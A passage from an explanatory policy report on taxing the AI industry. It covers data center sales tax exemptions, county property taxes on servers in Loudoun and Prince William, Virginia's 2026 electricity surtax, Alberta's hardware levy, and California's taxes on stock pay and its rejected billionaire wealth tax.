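A state that keeps its exemption while others repeal theirs may also be offering more than it needs to. In Slattery's auction model, the winner has to beat only the runner-up's bid, so when other states withdraw, the winner can offer less and still get the project. But the state's legislature may credit the exemption for new data centers and leave it in place.

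The retreat is more likely to last if states have come to value data centers less. Brass says local opposition in his district "probably flipped me 100%" on Georgia's exemption, and The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that Governor Greg Abbott asked for repeal along with rules on power, water and noise. A state that would rather not have another data center loses nothing when its neighbor gets one. If voters in most states don't want more data centers, fewer states will compete for them, and those that still do can charge more tax without any agreement among them. If voters in only some states feel this way, the data centers will go to the other states, which will decide whether to tax them.

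## Property and electricity taxes on data centers

Servers that are exempt from sales tax can still be subject to property tax, which local governments in many states charge every year on business equipment as well as on land and buildings. Some Virginia counties have sharply raised their property tax rates on computers, while the state still exempts the same machines from sales tax. In July 2026 the state added a tax on the electricity that data centers use.

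### How a county taxes servers

Counties usually value equipment by formula. The assessor starts with the original price, counts a smaller share of it each year, and applies the tax rate to the result. According to Walczak's *State Taxation of Data Centers*, Loudoun County, outside Washington, D.C., counts 50 percent of a server's price in the first year and 10 percentage points less in each of the next four. The share then stays at 10 percent for as long as the company keeps the server. Loudoun's rate is $4.15 per $100 of taxable value.

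| Year | Share of the price that counts | Tax on $1 billion of servers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | $20.75 million |
| 2 | 40% | $16.6 million |
| 3 | 30% | $12.45 million |
| 4 | 20% | $8.3 million |
| 5 | 10% | $4.15 million |
| Total | | $62.25 million |

A 6 percent sales tax on the same servers would raise $60 million, so Loudoun collects slightly more over five years than companies avoid in sales tax.

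The depreciation schedule matters as much as the tax rate. Santa Clara County, in Silicon Valley, taxes equipment on 73, 47 and 30 percent of its price in the first three years, which adds up to as much as Loudoun taxes in five. Schedules also affect when companies replace equipment. In Loudoun, replacing $1 billion of five-year-old servers with new ones at the same price raises the next annual bill from $4.15 million to $20.75 million. Walczak warns that companies may keep old machines longer, or wait to replace them until just after the county's valuation date. The effect is probably small for AI chips, since the extra $16.6 million is less than 2 percent of what the new servers cost.

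Buildings are taxed at a lower rate than computers, but they can't be moved to another jurisdiction. Loudoun taxes real estate at $0.805 per $100 of value, according to Blue Ridge Leader, or about $8 million a year on a $1 billion building. Real estate can still raise as much tax revenue as computers. Prince William County, Loudoun's neighbor, collected $221.8 million from data centers' land and buildings in 2025 and $218.1 million from their computers, according to its *2025 Data Center Industry Tax Revenue Report* (2026). Virginia generally counts generators, cooling systems and substations as part of the building, unless a tenant has the right to remove them.

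The tax on real estate also captures some location rent. Prince William County values a finished data center mainly by how much power its owner can lease to tenants, so the assessment rises when sites with power are scarce. The county's *Revenues* (2026) reports that data centers appreciated by 27 percent in 2025, against about 3 percent for other commercial property. But a 2022 state law requires counties to value the electrical and cooling equipment at replacement cost minus wear, which leaves out much of the premium a buyer would pay for equipment already connected to the grid.

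### Loudoun's reliance on data centers

Loudoun County actively sought tax revenue from data centers. It began marketing itself as Data Center Alley around 2008 and made approvals easier in 2014. Buddy Rizer, the county's economic development director, told City Journal that data centers "provide tax revenue, and they don't put a drain on services." He considered speed and certainty the county's main advantages.

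Data centers should bring Loudoun County $1.3 billion in 2027, according to Royal Examiner's *As Virginia Officials Weigh Data Center Pushback*. Rizer (2025), in *Workloads, Watts, and Where They Land*, estimated that they provide 38 percent of the county's general fund revenue while occupying less than 3 percent of its land. The Loudoun Coalition, a residents' group, calculates in *FY 2027 Budget* (2026) that they provide 45 percent of local taxes in the fiscal 2027 budget. The two percentages are not directly comparable because they cover different years and a general fund also includes money from sources other than local taxes.

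This revenue is hard to predict because much of it depends on when companies buy servers. Loudoun overestimated its revenue one year because problems with the power grid delayed equipment upgrades, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Virginia's Loudoun County considers revenue stabilization fund*. Its budget managers then considered setting aside more than $70 million against future shortfalls. Prince William underestimated its revenue for fiscal 2026. It budgeted $218 million from all businesses' equipment, but data centers alone produced $241 million.

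A county could lose revenue even if all its data centers stayed, because companies could replace their servers less often. On Loudoun's schedule, a company that replaces $1 billion of servers every three years pays an average of $16.6 million a year. If it replaced them every five years instead, it would pay an average of $12.45 million a year, a quarter less.

### Higher rates in Prince William and Henrico

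Prince William County raised its tax rate on computers from $2.15 to $3.70 per $100, then to $4.15 for 2025 and $4.50 for 2026. AI Now Institute's *Institute Aggressive Taxation on Hyperscaler Data Centers* notes that the rate applies to every business. In a letter quoted in Bristow Beat's *Prince William County expected to hike data center taxes*, a business representative complained that the county would hurt over 5,000 businesses to raise less than $1 million from them.

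Construction continued, and companies finished ten large data centers in the county in 2025. The capacity of its fully equipped data centers grew from 862 to 1,483 megawatts, and tax revenue from the industry rose 59 percent, from $293.7 million to $465.9 million. At the old rate of $3.70, the computers would have brought in about $24 million less, so the 2025 rate increase accounts for only about a seventh of the revenue growth. The rest came mainly from new buildings, more equipment and higher property values.

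The ten finished buildings are weak evidence of how companies respond to the tax, because their owners had probably committed to them before the first increase. The 17 buildings under construction at the end of 2025 are better evidence. If they take the 12 to 18 months that JLARC considers typical, work on most of them began after the rate reached $3.70. On Loudoun's schedule, the increase from $2.15 to $4.15 would add $30 million over five years to the tax on $1 billion of servers, half of what the sales tax exemption saves. If the exemption decided nearly every project, as JLARC's 90 percent estimate implies, a tax increase half that size should have left far fewer buildings under construction.

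But a company that needs to be in Northern Virginia could not get a lower rate by moving to Loudoun, which also charges $4.15. Prince William's experience therefore shows that a county can raise its rate to match a neighbor's, but it doesn't show that a county could go far above it. Demand for AI computing was also growing quickly, and some companies may have bought their land years earlier. Local resistance and a flawed rezoning, rather than the tax rate, caused the county's best-known setback. They led a company owned by the investment firm Blackstone to abandon its part of Digital Gateway, a proposed 2,100-acre campus, according to TaxProf Blog's *Virginia Rewrites the Tax Bargain for AI Data Centers*.

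In 2025, Henrico County, near Richmond, raised its rate from $0.40 per $100, less than a tenth of Loudoun's rate, to $2.60. Under Loudoun's depreciation schedule, the five-year tax on $1 billion of servers would rise from $6 million to $39 million, still well below what Loudoun collects. The tax would not necessarily be the cause of a slowdown in Henrico, because the county has also tightened its oversight of data centers, and residents' concerns have led developers to withdraw some proposals in the Richmond area, according to SWVA Today.

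### One project, two budgets

A county and its state can agree on the facts and still disagree about the exemption. Suppose the sales tax on $1 billion of servers would be $60 million, with $50 million going to the state and $10 million to the county. The state collects $20 million in other taxes from each project, as in the earlier example, and the county collects $62.25 million in property tax. By the break-even formula, the exemption pays for itself in the state's budget only if at least 71 percent of the projects would not have come without it, while the county's budget breaks even at 14 percent.

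If the true share is 30 percent, the state loses $29 million for every project that uses the exemption and the county gains about $12 million, for a combined loss of $17 million. A county with low property taxes has less reason to defend the exemption. At Henrico's old rate, the county's break-even share would be about 63 percent.

The split also lets a county collect some of what the state gives up. A company with a large location rent would have stayed even if it had to pay sales tax. Since the state exempts it, the county can charge a higher property tax without driving the company away. Raising county rates would be harder if the state charged sales tax too, because both taxes would come out of the same rent.

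Understandably, then, Rizer wants Virginia's legislators to keep the state's promises to the industry. But county governments also answer to people who live near data centers, and Loudoun's supervisors scheduled a September 2026 vote on pausing new applications.

### Virginia's 2026 settlement

Virginia's legislators spent months of 2026 arguing over the state's sales tax exemption for data centers, which costs about $1.6 billion a year. The Senate's budget would have ended the exemption on January 1, 2027. Inside Climate News' *Virginia Senate Proposes to End Data Center Tax Exemption in January* reported the industry's warning that this could halt investment in the state. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the House wanted to keep the exemption but require companies to remove most carbon-emitting power plants from their sites by July 2027, use clean energy sooner than the state's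 main utility must, and install cleaner backup generators.

Governor Abigail Spanberger opposed ending the exemption early. One concern, reported in Kiplinger's *Virginia Approves First-of-Its-Kind Data Center Power Consumption Tax*, was that breaking the promise to keep it until 2035 could damage Virginia's reputation for stability. With the state close to its first government shutdown, House and Senate leaders agreed on a compromise, and both chambers passed it on June 22 (Andrews 2026, *Senate, House pass $600M/year electricity consumption tax*). The exemption stays through 2035, with some new environmental rules, and data centers pay a surtax of 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour for two years.

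The Virginia General Assembly's *Data Center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026) sets out a surtax that runs from July 1, 2026 to June 30, 2028, with the first payment due in September 2026. It covers power that a data center generates for itself as well as power from a utility. Whoever holds the utility account owes the tax, so the owner of a colocation data center may have to recover it from tenants. The state keeps at most $600 million a year and refunds the rest, minus administrative costs, in proportion to what each company paid.

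A 100-megawatt data center running at full load all year uses 876 million kilowatt-hours and owes about $9.6 million before any refund. The industry used roughly 5,050 megawatts in 2024, according to News From The States. At full load, that would bring in $487 million. Revenue reaches the $600 million cap when average use is about 6,200 megawatts, and the budget projected the full $600 million in both years.

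The state refunds any revenue above the cap. If data centers used an average of 8,000 megawatts, the refund would reduce the effective rate to 0.86 cents per kilowatt-hour. A company that expanded would then pay more, but the other companies would get larger refunds and the state would receive nothing extra. Yancey (2026), in *Taxes from data center electricity helps lower health insurance rates*, warns that the surtax could give Virginia a reason to want more data centers. The cap weakens that incentive for now, but the incentive would return if legislators renewed the tax in 2028 with a higher cap.

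The surtax raises $600 million, a little over a third of the exemption's official cost of $1.6 billion. Uptime Institute cautions against comparing the two too directly, because the exemption's cost includes local revenue and rises and falls with construction. Repeal would have raised less than $1.6 billion, since some of the exempt investment would not have come without the exemption. If about 63 percent of that investment depended on the exemption, repeal would raise as much as the surtax, before counting other taxes. At JLARC's figure of 90 percent, the surtax would raise far more than repeal.

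TaxProf Blog called the settlement "essentially what industry lobbyists asked for." The cap limits what companies pay each year, and the tax expires after two years, while the exemption covers several more rounds of server purchases. A company that began a data center in July 2026 would owe the surtax for only a few months after opening, if at all. Most of the burden falls on existing data centers that cannot leave within two years.

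The industry also had less bargaining power than before. Companies had long defended the exemption by threatening to go elsewhere, but other states had begun to consider restrictions and moratoriums, according to E&E News' *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers*. Senate Democrats concluded they could demand more. Several senators still want to repeal the exemption, and a legislative panel has until December 15, 2026 to recommend ways for the state to collect revenue directly from data centers, according to the Virginia House Appropriations Committee's *Joint Subcommittee on Tax Policy*.

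### Electricity as a measure of computing

Governments can measure electricity more easily than most things they might tax. Utilities already meter it, and a company cannot shift kilowatt-hours to a subsidiary in another state on paper, as it can with profit. Power that a data center generates itself is harder to measure, so Virginia requires operators to report it every quarter and pay the surtax on it every month. Without this rule, a company could avoid the surtax by building its own gas plant. An older Virginia tax on large electricity users does not cover self-generated power, according to Bacon's Rebellion's *Data Centers Will Pay Same Tax on Solar Power as on Coal*. But that tax is $875 per million kilowatt-hours, compared with $11,000 for the surtax, so few companies would build a plant to avoid it.

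An electricity tax can also make companies pay for harm they cause nearby, such as pollution and strain on the grid. Economists call a tax set equal to such harm a Pigouvian tax. Virginia's surtax is only a rough version, because it charges the same whether the power comes from solar or coal, and whether it is used at midnight or on the hottest afternoon of the year. Above the cap, the average charge per kilowatt-hour falls as the industry uses more.

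The tax has a bigger weakness as a way to reach AI rents, which is that it doesn't vary with them. Two data centers that each use 100 megawatts owe the same $9.6 million, even if one earns $60 million a year above the normal return and the other earns nothing above it. The tax is also lightest on the most expensive chips. The table uses the two kinds of equipment from the earlier example and assumes that the equipment and the surtax last five years.

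| Tax on $1 billion of equipment over five years | AI servers using 30 megawatts | Ordinary servers using 100 megawatts |
|---|---|---|
| Sales tax at 6% (not charged, because of the exemption) | $60 million | $60 million |
| Loudoun's property tax | $62 million | $62 million |
| Virginia's electricity surtax | $14 million | $48 million |

Companies that buy mostly AI chips therefore benefited especially from the settlement. An electricity surtax of 3.8 cents per kilowatt-hour would equal 1 percent of the price of AI servers each year, but 3.3 percent of the price of ordinary servers. Businesses that run ordinary cloud services would have a strong reason to leave before the state collected much from AI.

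Companies can respond to an electricity tax faster than to a tax on buildings. A company with data centers in several states can send a computing job to Ohio instead of Virginia almost at once. But it needs a free server in Ohio, and leaving its Virginia servers idle is expensive. If $1 billion of AI servers last three years, they lose about $333 million of value a year, while the surtax on their power is under $3 million. Companies will therefore run their Virginia servers as long as they have enough work to fill them. The tax has more effect on where they install new servers, and on where they run flexible work when they have spare capacity elsewhere.

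The surtax also gives companies a reason to buy more efficient chips, whereas a property tax makes replacing old chips more expensive. A data center that did the same work with 50 megawatts instead of 100 would save $4.8 million a year in surtax. As chips improve, companies could do more computing for each dollar of tax, so a fixed rate per kilowatt-hour would capture a shrinking share of what AI produces.

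North Carolina's new 7 percent tax on data centers' electricity rises with the price of power. When power costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the tax is about half a cent per kilowatt-hour, roughly half of Virginia's surtax. Unlike Virginia's surtax, it has no two-year limit.

### Alberta's levy on hardware

Alberta plans to tax the computer hardware in large data centers at 2 percent of its value starting December 31, 2026, according to BLG (2025), a Canadian law firm. The tax would apply to data centers that connect to the province's grid and draw at least 75 megawatts. A data center with $1 billion of new servers would owe $20 million, close to Loudoun's first-year property tax. Alberta chose this method because it does not tax data center equipment through sales or property taxes.

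Companies can subtract the levy from their provincial corporate income tax. News reports, including CTV News' *Alberta government proposes levy on AI data centres*, call the levy deductible, but two law firms, BLG and Bennett Jones (in *Alberta Advances Regulatory Changes to Facilitate Data Centre Development*), describe a credit. A credit is worth much more than a deduction because it reduces the tax bill dollar for dollar. The levy therefore works as a minimum tax. A company that owes a $20 million levy and $5 million in income tax pays $20 million in total, while one that owes the same levy and $30 million in income tax pays $30 million, as it would without the levy.

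A minimum tax of this kind suits an industry that can report its profit elsewhere, because a company that does so still owes the levy on its servers. But a data center that truly makes no profit owes the levy too. Industry executives told The Logic (2025) that the plan could slow investment.

Alberta also treats self-generated power differently from Virginia. True North Wire's *Alberta overhauls fiscal and investment laws with omnibus bill* (2025) reports that Alberta's rate depends on how much electricity a data center takes from the grid, and that Nate Glubish, the province's technology minister, wants to encourage projects that bring their own power. This approach protects the grid but, unlike Virginia's surtax, rewards a company for building a gas plant.

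Alberta's municipalities tax the land and buildings, and may postpone that tax for up to 15 years, according to Lexpert's *Alberta government to implement levy framework for large-scale data centres*. The province collects the levy on the hardware. When a company fills an existing building with more expensive chips, an Alberta town collects no extra property tax, whereas Loudoun County collects more the next year.

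## California's taxes on AI stock pay and fortunes

California never exempted data centers' servers from sales tax, and it has fewer data centers than Virginia or Texas. But many of the people who have grown rich from AI live there, and the state taxes their income at some of the highest rates in the country. Stock pay at ten technology companies alone brings the state about $14 billion a year, more than twenty times what Virginia expects from its electricity surtax. In November 2026, California's voters made the high income tax rates permanent but rejected a new tax on billionaires' fortunes.

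### One employee's stock grant

Technology companies often pay employees partly in restricted stock units, which are promises to deliver shares in installments as long as the employee stays. Each delivery is called vesting. According to California's Legislative Analyst's Office, the legislature's nonpartisan budget adviser, the shares count as ordinary income, like wages, at their market price on the day they vest. The employer usually sells some of them and sends the money to the federal and state governments as an advance payment of the employee's income tax, known as withholding.

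Suppose an engineer at Anthropic has 4,000 units, and 1,000 vest each year. The company first sold shares to the public in November at $83 each, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). If 1,000 of her units vest at that price, she has $83,000 of income. Yu (2026), in *Becerra faces $2 billion budget deficit as potential AI bust looms*, puts the state's tax rates on top earners at 10 to 12 percent. At 10 percent, she owes California $8,300. If the share price doubles by the next year, she owes $16,600 on the next 1,000 units, and if it halves she owes $4,150, although she is doing the same job.

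Much of this income is rent, meaning pay beyond what she needed to take the job. If the shares were worth $20 when she accepted, her offer included about $20,000 of stock a year. The other $63,000 is rent, so taxing it would not have kept her from taking the job.

California would still tax part of her stock pay after she left, because it taxes pay for work done in the state wherever the worker now lives. If she spends three of the four years between the grant and the last vesting date in California and then moves to Texas, California still taxes three-quarters of her pay from the last 1,000 shares. But any rise in the share price after vesting is a capital gain, which is taxed by the state where she lives when she sells, so California gets nothing from that gain if she moves to Texas first. Its tax on stock pay is therefore partly origin-based, while its tax on later gains is residence-based.

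Employees of a private company cannot easily sell shares to pay the tax, so many private companies have units vest only after the employee has worked long enough and the company has gone public. Several years of grants can then vest at once. Stanciuc (2026), in *California expected a tax bonanza from AI IPOs*, gave three reasons why the state might collect less than it hoped. Some companies' units vest with time alone, some employees had already sold shares in arranged sales before the company went public, and rich shareholders can borrow against their shares instead of selling. California has already collected some of the tax from early vesting and early sales, though at a lower share price, while borrowing can postpone the tax for life.

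### What the state collects

The Legislative Analyst's Office estimated on December 2, in *California Economy and Taxes* (2026), that stock pay at ten large technology companies accounts for 13 percent of state income tax withholding and nearly 40 percent of its growth so far in 2026. The nonprofit news organization CalMatters reported that the share of withholding was about 10 percent in 2024 and 2025, and a little over 6 percent when the office first made the calculation three years earlier.

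The office estimates these amounts from companies' financial reports and assumptions about how many of their employees live in California, rather than by counting tax payments. Some of the money comes from outside AI. The 2025 analysis covered twelve companies, including Apple, Intuit and PayPal as well as Nvidia, Google and Meta.

The $14 billion does not include Anthropic. Its share sale produced about $1 billion of withholding in November, which helped push the month's total 42 percent above the year before. Another $1.6 billion of the increase came from the timing of a holiday. Without these two effects, withholding would have grown by about 8 percent.

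If California received about 10 percent of the value of the vested shares, $1 billion of withholding implies roughly $10 billion of stock pay. That is less than 1 percent of Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation in the sale. Most of the company's value belongs to founders, investors and employees who already own their shares, and California will tax their gains only if they sell while living there.

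### A budget that depends on a few share prices

If the ten companies' share prices fell by half and the same number of units vested, the state would lose about $7 billion a year. Companies might grant more units to make up for the lower price, but that would take time.

California's full exposure to the stock market goes beyond stock units at the largest technology companies. In late 2022, when technology shares slumped, withholding fell by nearly $3 billion from a year earlier, and the Legislative Analyst's Office attributes only a small part of that drop to those units. In 2025 the rest of withholding grew at an annual rate of about 8 percent, even though employment was flat and total pay rose only about 2 percent. The office suspects that the stock market also drove this growth, in ways its data do not capture. Shareholders also pay tax on capital gains, and most of that tax is not collected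 through withholding.

In May 2026, the office raised its revenue forecast to $25 billion above the governor's January budget, almost entirely because of enthusiasm about AI and the stock market boom that came with it. It warned that the money would probably not last.

In November, the Legislative Analyst's Office's *The 2027-28 Budget* (2026) described the boom as a likely speculative bubble. The office deliberately used a revenue forecast lower than recent tax collections suggested, and still expected a $2 billion deficit at the end of fiscal 2027–28. Yu reports that the deficit would grow to $15 billion a year by 2028–29. In the office's scenario where share prices peak at the end of 2026 and crash during 2027, annual deficits exceed $30 billion and reach $35 billion by 2028–29. California's savings and ability to borrow would not cover those deficits, even though its constitution requires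 the state to save part of its windfalls.

Some of this volatility is unavoidable in a tax on rent, because rent rises and falls faster than sales or wages. Virginia's surtax is steadier because data centers use electricity whether or not their owners are making money. California gets more from the boom but cannot safely promise the money to programs that cost the same every year. According to Yu, closing a $15 billion gap would mean undoing roughly all the expansions of state services since 2019–20, or passing a new tax that raises more than the existing tax on top earners.

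### How Proposition 40 would have worked

The income tax does not cover gains on assets that people haven't sold. The California Budget & Policy Center, a research group, notes that Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, sold no Alphabet shares and received no dividends or pay from the company in 2019, 2020 or 2023, so they probably owed no income tax on their Alphabet holdings in those years. SEIU-United Healthcare Workers West, a union of health care workers, sponsored Proposition 40, a ballot measure to tax such fortunes directly. It would have charged California's billionaires a one-time tax of 5 percent of their net worth, mainly to replace federal health care money that the state was losing.

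Under the California Secretary of State's *Text of Proposed Laws*, the tax would have applied to people who lived in California on January 1, 2026, based on the wealth they held on December 31, 2026. Someone worth $1.1 billion or more would have owed 5 percent of the whole fortune. The rate fell by 0.1 percentage point for every $2 million below that, so a person with $1.04 billion would have owed 2 percent, or $20.8 million. Taxpayers could have paid over five years, with an extra charge of 7.5 percent a year on the unpaid balance.

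The measure counted assets worldwide, with some exceptions, such as directly owned real estate and most pensions. It valued shares in public companies at their market price. It valued a private company at its book value (roughly, its assets minus its debts) plus 7.5 times its average annual profit. That formula would badly undervalue an AI startup with no profit, so the measure generally set a minimum equal to the price investors had paid in the previous two years.

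Suppose a founder owns 2 percent of a private AI company with a book value of $10 billion and no profit. Investors recently valued the company at $500 billion. Her stake is worth $200 million under the formula, and she owes nothing. It is worth $10 billion at the investors' valuation, and she owes $500 million. If that was more than all her publicly traded assets, she could have signed a contract to pay 5 percent of whatever she later took out of the company, and the contract would still have bound her if she left the state.

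The January date was the measure's main defense against tax competition, because a billionaire who moved to Texas in February 2026 would have owed as much as one who stayed. To stop people from avoiding the tax by nominally giving away their wealth, the measure also counted most large gifts made after October 15, 2025.

But the date did not remove every reason to leave. The sponsors filed the measure 77 days before January 1, which gave billionaires some time to move. Those who stayed might also fear a second tax, just as companies may stop building in a state that raises taxes on finished data centers. Galle, Gamage and colleagues, who helped draft the measure, answer in *Expert Report on the California 2026 Billionaire Tax* that another tax would need a new ballot measure or a two-thirds vote in both houses of the legislature. The Hoover Institution's *PROP 40* points out that California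 kept a temporary tax increase from 2012 in place far longer than voters were first told.

### Three estimates of the revenue

Galle and colleagues started with *Forbes* magazine's list of 213 California billionaires, who were worth $2.182 trillion on January 1, 2026. A 5 percent tax on that amount is $109 billion. They subtracted 10 percent for avoidance and evasion and rounded the result to $100 billion.

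| Source | Revenue from the tax | Effect on income tax | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galle and colleagues | $100 billion | Very small | Nearly all billionaires on the list still owe the tax |
| Legislative Analyst's Office | Tens of billions of dollars | Possible loss of less than $1 billion a year | Some avoid the tax or leave; the amount is very uncertain |
| Hoover Institution | About $40 billion | Loss large enough to leave the state $25 billion worse off | Many have left, and more will |

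A separate Hoover paper gave even lower figures of about $30 billion in revenue and a net loss of $38.9 billion, according to Newsweek's *California voters reject billionaire tax, exposing democratic divide* (2026).

The biggest disagreement is about who still lived in California. Hoover counts six billionaires who publicly left before January 1, including Page and Brin, with a combined $536 billion. Galle and colleagues doubt that many such moves would have legally ended California residency. The state considers where a person's home, family and business ties are, and few people can move all of these in a few weeks. If all six had ended their residency, the drafters' method would give about $74 billion instead of $98 billion. Hoover's estimate of $40 billion therefore also relies on other reductions, such as lower valuations, excluded real estate and unannounced departures.

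Whether California would have come out ahead depends on how much income tax it would lose later. If the state loses L dollars in the first year, and that loss grows by g percent a year forever, its value today is

L / (r − g)

where r is the interest rate used to compare future money with present money. For a tax that raises $40 billion to leave the state $25 billion worse off, the lost income tax has to be worth $65 billion today. Galle and colleagues estimate that all of California's billionaires together pay around $3 billion a year in state income tax. If every one of them left for good, the loss would be worth $65 billion when r is 4.6 percentage points higher than g. With the same interest and growth rates, a loss of $1 billion a year, the top of the Analyst's range, would be worth about $22 billion, and the state would be $18 billion ahead.

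Hoover's conclusion thus holds only if most billionaires leave, their tax payments grow almost as fast as the interest rate, or they pay much more income tax than the drafters think. Hoover adds that companies and jobs may follow their founders out of the state. Its $25 billion figure does not include that cost, which nobody has estimated well.

### The campaign and the vote

Billionaires had a strong incentive to fight the measure. *California Prop 40 results* (Backus, 2026) reports that Brin gave $102 million to Building a Better California, the committee that led the opposition. Galle and colleagues value Brin's Alphabet shares at about $120 billion, so the tax on them would have been about $6 billion. His contribution was less than 2 percent of that. The committee raised more than $333 million, and opponents raised about ten times as much as supporters.

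Democrats were divided. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Ro Khanna supported the tax, while Governor Gavin Newsom opposed it, warning that rich residents would leave. Newsweek reports that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, agreed to stay in California for eight years, barring unforeseen circumstances, in return for non-voting shares that he could sell to pay the tax without losing control of the company.

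Voters rejected Proposition 40 by 52.9 to 47.1 percent in the November 9 count. Its opponents had also put two measures on the ballot, each written to conflict with the tax. Proposition 41, which failed, would have required the state auditor to review programs before a special tax to fund them could go on the ballot, according to CBS News' *California voters reject Prop. 41, which could have invalidated billionaire tax*. Proposition 42 passed narrowly, leading by 2.6 points with an estimated 96 percent of votes counted, according to a November 13 Associated Press report quoted in Political Wire's *California Voters Pass Ban On Wealth Taxes* (2026). The state has until December 11 to publish certified results, according to the California Secretary of State's *Election Results* (2026).

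Proposition 42 bans new taxes on personal property, including financial assets, business holdings and intellectual property. It also bans most retroactive taxes. *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections* (Yu, Hwang and Kuang, 2026) reports that billionaires provided most of its funding, $159 million, though advertisements presented it as protection for pensions and retirement accounts. Legislators can no longer pass a wealth tax as an ordinary law. The measure restricts the union less, because although the union would have to amend the state constitution, Proposition 40 already included such an amendment. The union has said it may return to the ballot in 2028.

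Hwang, Yu and Kuang (2026) point out in *Tax the rich — sometimes* that the voters who rejected the wealth tax also approved a tax on high incomes, Proposition 3. The result therefore does not mean that Californians oppose taxing the rich. Proposition 3 kept rates that people were already paying, and it did not face the $333 million campaign that opponents ran against the wealth tax. If Page and Brin did change their legal residence, California has lost their future income tax and collected nothing from the wealth tax that drove them away.

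### Do rich people move to avoid taxes?

Most studies find that a modest increase in income tax drives away very few high earners. In *Millionaire Migration and State Taxation of Top Incomes* (2011), the sociologists Cristobal Young and Charles Varner studied New Jersey, which in 2004 raised its tax on income above $500,000 by 2.6 percentage points. They used state tax records to compare people who paid the higher rate with people who earned $200,000 to $500,000 and did not. After the increase, departures changed by similar amounts in both groups, which suggests that the tax drove few people out. The response was stronger among people of retirement age and those who lived entirely on investments.

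Young, Varner and two economists at the US Treasury later examined federal tax records for everyone who earned at least $1 million in any year from 1999 to 2011. About 2.4 percent of these people moved to another state each year, compared with 2.9 percent of the general population. People with high incomes tend to have families, businesses and professional contacts that are hard to move.

Joshua Rauh and Ryan Shyu found a larger effect in California. Their *Behavioral Responses to State Income Taxation of High Earners* uses state tax records from before and after Proposition 30, the 2012 measure that raised top rates by up to 3 percentage points. The following year, an extra 0.8 percent of taxpayers in the top bracket left, mostly for states with no income tax. Those who stayed also reported less income than similar high earners who filed California returns but lived elsewhere. The two responses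 cost the state 45 percent of the revenue that the increase would otherwise have raised from these taxpayers in the first year.

Most of that loss came from people who stayed but delayed or reduced their taxable income. Proposition 30 raised the tax rate on income above $1 million from 10.3 to 13.3 percent. If 0.8 percent of that income left the state, California lost revenue equal to about 0.08 percent of the total income above $1 million and gained nearly 3 percent of it by taxing the rest at the higher rate. Departures would matter more over time if they continued at this pace every year.

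Two studies by the economists Enrico Moretti and Daniel Wilson show that some groups are much more mobile. *The Effect of State Taxes on the Geographical Location of Top Earners* (2017) follows scientists in the top 5 percent by number of patents. When income after tax rose by 1 percent in one state relative to another, the number of these scientists moving to the first state eventually grew by about 1.8 percent. This is an increase in the number who move, not in the number who live there, so the effect on the state's total is small at first and builds up over years.

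In *Taxing Billionaires* (2023), Moretti and Wilson studied the *Forbes* list of the 400 richest Americans. Until 2001, a federal tax credit canceled out state estate taxes for the very rich, so where they died did not affect their tax bill. After Congress phased out the credit, the number of people on the list who lived in states with an estate tax fell by 35 percent compared with other states. Older billionaires were the most likely to move. Most states would still gain more from an estate tax than they would lose in income tax. California was an exception because its high income tax rates mean it loses more when a billionaire leaves.

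These findings are consistent if people weigh the tax they would save against the drawbacks of moving. New Jersey's increase cost someone who earned $1 million about $13,000 a year. A state estate tax could take up to 16 percent of a fortune, and Proposition 40 would have taken $500 million from someone worth $10 billion. The evidence on million-dollar earners is therefore a poor guide to how billionaires would respond to a tax on wealth. The estate tax study is a better guide, but a person could avoid an estate tax by moving at any time before death, whereas Proposition 40 used a residency date that had already passed.

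### Gains already made and companies not yet started

A person who has made a fortune in California can do little to avoid a tax based on where she lived last year, but she can avoid California tax on gains in unsold shares by moving before she sells. A founder with $1 billion of such gains would owe California about $133 million if she sold while living there, and nothing if she first became a resident of Texas. This incentive to move exists even without a wealth tax, and it grows with share prices. It applies most to founders and early investors, whose gains are mainly in shares they already own. An employee who moves before her stock units vest will still owe California tax on the pay she earned there.

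Someone choosing where to start a company has more freedom, because she has no employees to move and may have few ties to any state. But she has no fortune to tax and probably never will. Galle and colleagues argue that a small tax after great success would matter little to her compared with the advantages of starting in California. The Hoover Institution expects founders to go where taxes are lower, and cites Tesla and Oracle as companies that shifted their growth to other states. Both were already large when they moved their headquarters, so their moves are weak evidence of where new companies will start.

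Under the condition that Baldwin and Krugman use for a cluster, a founder who expects to pay 5 percent of any fortune once still does better in California if starting there makes her expected fortune at least 5.3 percent larger (1/0.95). An AI company that needs experienced researchers and investors who know the field could easily gain that much from being in the San Francisco Bay Area. If she expects to pay the tax five times, she would keep only 77 percent of her fortune, so starting in California would have to make it 29 percent larger.

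Founders' beliefs about future taxes therefore matter more than the 5 percent rate, and no study has measured those beliefs. The scientists Moretti and Wilson studied are probably the nearest comparison, since they too have valuable skills and can choose among employers in several states. Their response to taxes took years to appear in full. If a wealth tax did discourage founders, the loss would not show in California's first budgets after the vote, because the companies they would have started there would not yet have paid much tax.

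## Taxes based on where AI is sold or used

Destination-based taxes depend on how much a company sells to customers in the state, so moving its servers or staff does not change what it owes. These taxes rely on customers staying where they are. A billionaire can leave California and a company can put its next servers in Ohio, but few people would move to another state to avoid the tax on a chatbot subscription.

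### One company under three taxes

Suppose an AI company has all its staff and $1 billion of servers in state A. It sells $1 billion of AI services a year and makes a $200 million profit. Customers in state B account for 10 percent of its sales, and customers in A for 5 percent. Both states charge a 2 percent property tax on equipment, a 5 percent corporate income tax and a 6 percent sales tax on AI services.

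The property tax raises $20 million for A and nothing for B. The company can avoid it by moving the servers to a state that does not tax equipment.

For the corporate income tax, each state uses a formula to decide how much of a company's profit it may tax. Most states with the tax now look only at sales, so B taxes a tenth of this company's profit:

5% × $200 million × ($100 million ÷ $1 billion) = $1 million

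The location of the servers does not affect this calculation. It used to matter because most states gave equal weight to property, payroll and sales. Under that formula, A would collect $6.8 million instead of $0.5 million, but the company could avoid about half of that tax by moving its servers.

Customers in B pay $6 million in sales tax on top of the price of what they buy, and the company passes the money on to the state.

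| Tax | A collects | B collects | If the servers leave A | If the company makes no profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% property tax on servers | $20 million | $0 | A collects nothing | No change |
| 5% corporate income tax, divided by sales | $0.5 million | $1 million | No change | Neither state collects anything |
| 6% sales tax on AI services | $3 million | $6 million | No change | No change |

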